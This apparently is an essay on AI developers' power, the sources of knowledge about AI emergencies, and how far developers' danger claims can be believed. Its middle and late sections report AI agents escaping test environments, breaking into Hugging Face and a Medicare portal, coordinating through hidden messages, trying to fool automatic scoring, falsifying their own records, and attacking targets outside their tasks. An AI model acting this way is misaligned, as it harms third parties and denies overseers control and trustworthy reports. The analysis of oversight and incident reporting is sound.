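Companies generally don't have to sell everything they make. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that a trader who isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly may choose whom to deal with. Legislators have limited this freedom. Hotels may not turn guests away because of their race, and the Defense Production Act lets the president make firms put government orders first. But no American statute in 2026 required a developer to train a model or put it on general sale.

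The distinction between liberties and powers that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew in 1913 makes the objection more precise. Someone has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it, and a power if they can change what other people are legally allowed or obliged to do. A Weimar president who suspended freedom of assembly under article 48 used a power, because meetings that had been lawful could become crimes. Anthropic used only a liberty when it postponed pretraining in November 2026, because everyone outside the company kept the same rights and duties, apart from any contracts the delay affected.

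This argument covers pauses and withholding but not a pivotal act, because owning an AI doesn't give anyone the right to destroy other people's chips. Sceptics can call a pivotal act a very large crime and point out that nobody has committed one yet.

Some critics find it less reassuring that everything is lawful. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that technology firms escape accountability largely by legal means. They can move between countries while enforcement stays divided among small agencies, and trade-secret law hides much of what they do for governments. Firms with these options have little need to suspend a law. Veitch goes further, arguing that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", neither legal nor illegal, because software is not a legal person and sanctions cannot deter it. That seems wrong about the cases so far. Computer-crime and negligence laws are meant for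 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, though it is still an open question which people should answer for it.

### Schmitt was writing about states

Schmitt's exception concerned dangers to the existence of a state. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932) he held that a people exists politically only if it can tell its friends from its enemies and is prepared, in the extreme case, to fight. Unlike a state, OpenAI can't order anyone to kill or to risk being killed, and an employee who dislikes a pause can resign. A company can also go bankrupt without a people ceasing to exist politically.

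Schmitt argued against English pluralists such as Harold Laski, who treated the state as one association among many, alongside churches and trade unions. On Schmitt's view, calling a chief executive sovereign because he postponed a training run is much the same mistake.

Calling developers sovereigns also flatters them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, uses the term "silicon sovereigns" as a criticism, but executives might welcome it, especially if, as some sceptics suspect, their warnings also serve as advertising. The label can also distract from ordinary failings. Many cybersecurity practitioners thought that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because the company had neglected basic precautions. The remedies for negligence are inspections and perhaps lawsuits, and a theory of sovereignty adds little to either.

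Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar view from outside the field. The title refers to people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The two writers claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them. They find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and require less sweeping remedies. But they accept that AI could do terrible damage without being autonomous.

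But Schmitt doesn't exclude companies on principle. He allowed that an economic or religious group strong enough to decide on war would have become the political unit, whatever it was called. A developer that delays a product falls far short of this. Whether any company could reach that point depends on what it can do to others, so the sceptics can't settle the matter by pointing out that a company is not a state.

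### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known argument that there is no emergency. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think people can control it and its large economic and social effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean trivial.

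In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work. Electricity went through the same stages. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. They gained a lot only after redesigning whole factories around production lines and training workers differently, which took about 40 years. If AI spreads in this way, a sudden advance inside a company cannot transform the economy overnight. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

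Those figures are old, but Narayanan used newer evidence in a keynote published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He and his colleagues had tested models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same task right every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He thought the reorganisation of work had barely begun, even in software engineering.

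Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was going to hit or miss, and further measurements could settle which. They conclude that governments should reduce the uncertainty about AI before taking drastic steps that would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Yudkowsky would answer that the event that settles the question may kill everyone.

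The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) concedes that slow adoption doesn't restrain criminals, who can use a new tool without reorganising anything. What matters in their case is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool. The paper notes that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems, although in the early years of the internet a 15-year-old could bring down a major shopping site.

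They therefore want public money for resilience, which means protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Restricting a model may help in the short run, but they think openly downloadable models lag the best ones by only months. On that view, a developer that withholds a model does no more than give defenders a head start.

The same article describes an extraordinary government intervention as one that restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention may do only some of these things. A developer that withholds a model does the first two, since a hospital loses a useful tool because somebody else might use it to commit a crime. It cannot do the third, because there is no public process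 for it to bypass. Sceptics will say this proves that developers are not deciding on any exception, while critics will say that the lack of a public process is the problem.

The summer's break-ins tested the theory further. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which argued that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that policymakers should make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. But they did not consider controlling AI agents a solved problem, and they wanted standards for how AI companies organise themselves.

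These are ordinary remedies, but the attack only partly fits their original theory. They had predicted that a badly behaved system would be shut down and redesigned, and OpenAI did stop work and make repairs. But they had also expected most risks to come from using AI rather than developing it, and dangerous systems to fail at minor tasks before anybody trusted them with serious ones. OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them.

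Their theory also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. Schmitt's question is most pressing in war, so even a reader who accepts the rest of their theory needs another argument to cover military AI.

### Judging power by its effects

Critics of the sceptics reply that we should judge power by its effects on people. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made this argument about Amazon in a 2017 essay on "functional sovereignty". Large platforms govern an activity, such as retail or the letting of rooms, rather than a territory. Amazon uses property and contract to set the terms on which other firms sell, and to settle disputes that buyers and sellers might otherwise take to court. Its rules may matter more than the local council's to a merchant who depends on it for most sales. The comparison with a state has limits, because the merchant agreed to the terms and a court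 can overrule Amazon.

In *Corporate Sovereignty* (2013), the geographer Joshua Barkan argues that law created corporate power, whereas sceptics treat law as something that either restrains a company or gets suspended. States granted companies privileges and immunities because they expected public benefits in return, and he thinks both corporations and modern states depend on immunities from law that the law itself grants. If so, a corporation may never need to suspend the law, because it received its exemptions when it was created. This is a good corrective to the idea that companies are purely private, but it doesn't single out AI developers, since the owners of an incorporated bakery also have limited liability.

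Pasquale's test is therefore more useful. Applying it to AI means identifying which public functions a developer has taken over. Chesterman points out that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, the members of the United Nations committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. Chesterman also stresses that states keep considerable power over firms, markets and supplies, as American controls on chip exports show.

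### Musk, Starlink and Crimea

A decision by Elon Musk in 2022 tests the argument better than Amazon does, because it affected a war. Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and Musk said he refused an emergency request to extend Starlink there because agreeing would have made his company, SpaceX, complicit in a major act of war. People often repeat an incorrect version from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published in September 2023, in which Musk secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink near the Crimean coast as the drones approached. Musk replied that SpaceX had turned nothing off, because the service had never been active there.

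Isaacson accepted the correction. He explained that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that he had mistakenly believed Musk set the policy that night, when Musk had only reaffirmed it. Musk later added that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from activating the service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have activated it if the president had told him to. Much of the corrected account therefore rests on Musk's word.

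In July 2025, Reuters cited sources who said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, the order was much more serious than the Crimean refusal, because Ukrainian soldiers were using the service at the time.

The refusal did rest on a claim of extreme danger, since Musk feared that the attack would lead to a much larger war, possibly a nuclear one. But the refusal did not set aside any law. If he was right about the sanctions, the law supported refusing, and Ukraine was the party asking for an exception.

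Musk's decision was final for Ukraine's commanders, who had no way to appeal in time, but not for the United States, since Musk said he would have deferred to the president. He also gave the Ukrainians no orders. But they could not carry out the attack as planned without a connection, and no other company could supply an equivalent one that night. The effect was nearly the same as an order to call off the attack, but it was temporary, and Ukraine sent sea drones against Sevastopol on 29 October.

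Musk decided, based on his own estimate of the nuclear risk, whether another country's military operation could go ahead. This was well short of deciding on war, and it was not a decision on the exception in Schmitt's full sense. An account based on property rights describes his legal position correctly but leaves out most of what mattered to Ukraine.

Like Musk, a developer that withholds a model lawfully refuses the use of something it owns because it fears what users would do, and outsiders bear some of the consequences. But the developer usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, whereas Musk had to judge how Russia would respond, which governments were better placed to do. A rival may also release a comparable model within months, while Ukraine needed a connection within hours. And Ukraine's forces already depended on Starlink, but nobody depends on a model that has never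 been released. A developer that cut off an army or a hospital already using its model would be much closer to Musk's position.

### What would count against the sceptics

If the sceptics are right, rivals will soon match any model a developer withholds, and the decision to withhold it will stop mattering without anyone overruling it. Courts and regulators will also deal with rogue agents as they deal with other defective products. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two directly testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to persuasion experiments that use small charitable donations, since people often give to charity anyway.

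The sceptics' case would be weaker if one developer kept an important capability to itself for years while other people needed it for their safety. That developer would be choosing whom to protect, much as Musk chose how far his network would reach. The case would also be weaker if an AI escaped from a company whose precautions were good. OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 is a problem for the sceptics because it came after two months of tightened security. But OpenAI found several more ways out when it ran tests during the pause that followed, so its precautions were probably still poor.

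Narayanan says that his framework holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that this would change everything at once. He expects AI to improve itself mainly in ways that are easy to check, such as speed, and points out that a new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. The need for trials is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where he and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for anyone else to adapt.

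The property-rights argument does not depend on any of these forecasts. It would fail if a developer used its AI against other people's property or defied a lawful order because it thought the danger was too great to comply.

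## Who can know whether there is an emergency

Both sceptics and alarmists get much of their evidence from AI developers. Amodei's case for pausing on a company's own judgment assumes that companies see danger first, and a government has to learn of the danger from someone before it can declare an emergency. Chesterman argues that the leading AI companies increasingly control the expertise and infrastructure that effective governance needs. If a developer were the only one who could know that its model had become dangerous, it would in practice decide whether anyone declared an emergency, whatever the law said.

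Declaring an emergency takes raw data, an interpretation of the data, and the authority to announce what it means. Near a volcano, instruments record tremors, a geologist works out whether they point to an eruption, and a mayor orders people to leave. In an AI emergency, the developer would own most of the tools that collect the data and employ many of the people best able to interpret it. It could warn the public as freely as anyone else, but it couldn't order an evacuation.

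### What only the developer sees

Some raw data rarely leaves the company unless the company shares it:

- Test results before release, such as OpenAI's early evidence about Astra.
- Models that only the company's staff use. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer could have noticed anything odd about it.
- Incidents in training. The company keeps records of what a model did and of the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. A victim sees only what reaches its own computers.

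The amount of data is itself an obstacle. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for cases in which its AI had done things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's own models did much of the searching, on about 7,000 GPUs. A regulator that seized the records would need similar resources to make sense of them, and probably a developer's model.

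### Hugging Face found the intruder first

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion themselves and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then they had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out that a swarm of AI agents was responsible, and gone to the police, but they did not know whose model the agents were running on.

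OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation. The investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day.

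OpenAI had held relevant evidence for two months by then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another, and that on 26 May one reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

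This counts against the idea that only developers can know of an emergency. The company with by far the best data was the last to understand it, and the victim announced it. Knowledge is also divided within a company, so a researcher may have seen something alarming that never reaches the executive who could call a halt.

Hugging Face's staff could see that somebody had broken in, but not that the intruders had escaped from another company's tests, that similar behaviour had begun in May, or that the agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July. Only OpenAI could discover that it had lost control of its own AI. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

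Hugging Face also had trouble getting help to interpret the attack. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. They did not blame the filters as such, but a victim without such a model would have depended on developers for the tools to understand an attack that a developer's AI had carried out.

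### The Medicare portal and the 83 days

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. No Australian official noticed. OpenAI told the government by email on 10 September, about 12 weeks later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email.

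*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, sets out in order the documents that ministers later gave to parliament. They show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. So nobody knew for up to 54 days of the 83-day delay, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. The Medicare case is good evidence that developers monopolise the data, but weaker evidence that they monopolise knowledge, because for most of the delay the proof was unread in OpenAI's records.

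Kwon explained the last month of silence by saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. That was a bad rule here, though a careful scientist would follow it before publishing, because Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had its own server records and could have started checking them in August. Kwon conceded this and said OpenAI would in future notify people even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says OpenAI reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

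The government was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff opened the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a ministerial adviser pointed out that people would ask when it had been told. Officials also wanted some control over the announcement, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

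Nobody found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and officials rated the impact as low, so the incident was not an emergency. It did test the route a warning would have to take in a real emergency.

### Government testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. Developers take part by agreement, and in 2026 neither country had a general law requiring them to submit models.

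This testing gives officials an independent view of what a model can do. In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) cited the British institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step cyber operations. Officials could therefore know in general terms, without relying on OpenAI, that such an attack was possible.

But testing before release covers only the models that a company intends to release, so it would never have brought the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack to a government tester. A test also can't show what a model is doing elsewhere in the company at the time. The institute could measure how well a model breaks into computers, but that wouldn't have shown whether one had already done so, which was the question in July.

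### Investigators inside the company

Outside researchers can learn much more if a developer gives them access. In May 2026 METR published a report based on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on confidential information from all four. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments and some by hiding what they had done. METR therefore had evidence of the general problem two months before the Hugging Face incident, though it did not know what was happening in OpenAI's training runs that month.

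After the attack, two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had no more data than OpenAI, but they interpreted it better than OpenAI had in its first statement.

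The investigators still depended heavily on OpenAI, which chose the period to examine, mostly 7 to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published account. They took no payment, had more than a thousand complete transcripts, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. But their remit did not include the incidents in May and June, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, so most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. One critic wanted investigators with the powers of the US agency that examines air crashes, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate.

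METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It admits that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, which is acceptable for finding out what went wrong but too slow for deciding within hours whether to shut a system down.

Embedded evaluators could find out sooner, since they would be on site when an odd result appeared. But they would face the same problem as OpenAI's own team in May, when people noticed something and no action followed. They would improve on attentive employees only if they were allowed to report concerns outside the company without asking permission first.

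Even full access to an agent's records cannot guarantee that a developer knows what the agent did, because the agent may have falsified them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents they studied had tried to falsify these records, and had partly succeeded in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small and easy to spot. If more capable agents learned to do this well, the developer's raw data would no longer be reliable, and the developer might know as little as everyone else.

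### Employees who talk

Employees can reveal incidents that their company would rather not discuss. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and reportedly made over 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees claimed that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the claim about executives.

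Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a statement in which OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. That was true, but the lack of a standard was also a reason to ask the wiki's operators what they would have liked to know. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company did not immediately explain why it had waited.

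Leaks depend on luck and someone's courage. They seldom include the underlying records, so an outsider may learn that something happened without being able to judge how bad it was. An employee who sees only one project may also misread it. Since January 2026, California has protected staff who assess or manage the gravest risks from punishment for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The law doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist. European law can protect a person who goes public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

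### Duties to report and to submit to audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. This duty is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company has used.

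The definition of an incident is narrow, however. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified as deception, but the Medicare breach almost certainly would not have qualified.

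If it had, the 15 days would have run from 12 August at the latest, so OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to the Australian government. But the report would have gone to the California government, and the Act exempts such reports from public-records requests. The deadline also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. Any duty to report discovered breaches leaves this gap, which only a duty to monitor can close, because a company that never looks for breaches has nothing to report.

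New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers have added independent audits, which can show whether a company does the monitoring it claims to do. But audits are periodic, so they will rarely catch an incident while it is happening.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. But the Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the European market. It is doubtful how far it covers research prototypes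 that never leave an American company, and such prototypes caused the trouble in July.

In October, Australia was considering its own reporting law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. Anthropic also said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but no Australian official was able to check it.

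### The encryption scare of November 2026

In the second half of November, rumours spread that an AI had secretly broken the encryption that protects banking, email and much else. If the rumours had been true, the breach would have been a strong candidate for an emergency that only a developer knew about.

Anthropic knew first, because an internal research version of Claude had found the result. The company showed drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government. Other researchers heard about it after a mid-month workshop at MIT, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that the public got hints from vague posts by employees and from researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. With so little to go on, people guessed, and some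 wrongly concluded that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, had been broken.

The emergency disappeared when Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. One paper describes how a quantum computer, a machine that is still largely experimental, could attack a newer family of encryption designed to resist such machines. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that even the weakest versions of the new standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations to break, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The other three papers support the security of the same family. A panel of 21 cryptographers had seen the results in advance and issued an assessment the same day, which it called initial. A computer had verified the proofs, but human mathematicians had not yet checked them,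 and only AI models had compared the computer's version with the papers.

Outsiders could judge this case quickly because the evidence was mathematics, which a specialist can check without access to the company's computers. An agent's behaviour in a training run is much harder to share. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason to have kept such a harmless result secret for so long, and the rumours support his view. Anthropic could answer that nobody knew the result was harmless until the cryptographers had examined it.

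Governments may have seen more than the public has. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which protects the American government's secret communications, urged a faster move to stronger encryption. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, reported that the warning came after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses. Government agencies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't tell whether the disclosures went beyond Anthropic's four papers.

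OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, since nothing else would make it trustworthy. Chen's order lowers the chance that OpenAI will find something terrible and lose control of it. But OpenAI also won't know whether its models can break a widely used code, so it can't warn anyone before a less careful group finds out.

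## Whether a developer's claim of danger can be believed

Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a developer's warning, so they have to decide how far to trust the company. Most warnings about a particular model come with a decision to withhold it. One obvious reason to doubt them is that calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it as very capable.

OpenAI made the first well-known claim of this kind in 2019, about GPT-2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held something back between April and September 2026.

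| Model | The claim | The outside check and its result | What the developer lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | People might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | Research partners showed that extremists could adapt it; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | Lost almost no income; gained fame and some ridicule |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | It could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human | Britain's AI Security Institute found it the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack | Lost two months of general sales; gained close ties with large technology firms |
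| GPT-6 Astra's cyber features (OpenAI, September 2026) | "Critical" hacking ability under OpenAI's own framework | The same institute saw it attack targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs | Lost little, because ordinary customers could still have the rest of the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | It did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set | News reports rested on OpenAI's internal tests | Lost a public launch planned for October |
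| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, September 2026) | Unclear, since a restricted start need not mean danger | Unclear at launch | Probably lost little beyond some early sales |

### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

GPT-2 could sustain a plausible story for a page or more, which was startling in 2019, although it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the post, so some of the same people were involved in the danger claims of both 2019 and April 2026.

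OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November 2019 while outside partners studied it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that in one group of readers, 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had helped pick the samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

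By November, readers gave the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives this small difference as a reason for publishing. The medium version had scored 6.07, which weakens this reasoning. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, many small increases in credibility can add up to a large one.

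After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. OpenAI's own caution can hardly explain this, because by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later decided against it. Hugging Face and several others also held back their largest versions.

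The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm. The worry behind it was reasonable, since machine-written spam became common once better models arrived. But people who doubt later warnings can point to GPT-2, even though OpenAI was careful to call its release decision an experiment.

### What outsiders found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a much more specific claim in April 2026, when its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said it did not plan a general release of the model. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

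Some of these claims were easy to check. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg had already fixed the reported flaws, which required examining them. For many flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a longer text. When Anthropic publishes the full description of a flaw, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written that text by April. Anthropic therefore can't invent the flaws afterwards, but nobody can tell from a hash alone whether a flaw is serious.

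Anthropic claimed less danger than many people assumed. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and noted in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Managers chose to withhold it because of its hacking skills. Accusations that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to frighten people about human extinction are therefore misplaced.

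The best outside test came from Britain. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

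The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended network. The result is good evidence that the model was more dangerous than its predecessors, but it doesn't show how much damage a general release would have done.

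Anthropic overestimated its lead. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Three weeks after the announcement, the AI Security Institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later post by the institute gives 3 of 10, but with so few attempts this difference means very little. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

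On 30 April the independent programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. But OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version, so an ordinary customer could not necessarily do what the testers did.

In mid-June about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter about Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised it after the government had used Anthropic's own warnings of danger against the company and Anthropic had switched off two models. According to Newsday, the letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". It named rivals that could review code for flaws in a similar way, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

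The letter fits the institute's findings better than it seems to, because Mythos Preview could have been the first model to finish a long attack in April and still have had several near-equals by June. The signatories used such models in their work and wanted them back, so they had a motive to play down the danger. Yet they wrote that AI had been finding flaws and producing working attacks at superhuman levels since the previous year. If that is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was, but the danger was more widespread than the company had claimed.

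The timing of Anthropic's own announcements is more awkward for the company. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos model with safeguards that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but that day's post gave readers no indication that Anthropic would consider the problem manageable a week later.

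People other than the developer can also exaggerate a danger. *The Captured Exception* reports that a senior senator, attributing the story to the head of the security agency, said the restricted model had broken into nearly all the government's classified systems within hours. The event was a security exercise in which testers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the senator's office conceded that people should not take the story at face value.

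### The autumn cases

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

The outside check came after the release had begun. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3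 percent of runs. The attacks were simulated, but the result supports OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had restricted Astra's skills mainly to keep criminals from using them, and the test suggests that the model may also misuse them on its own.

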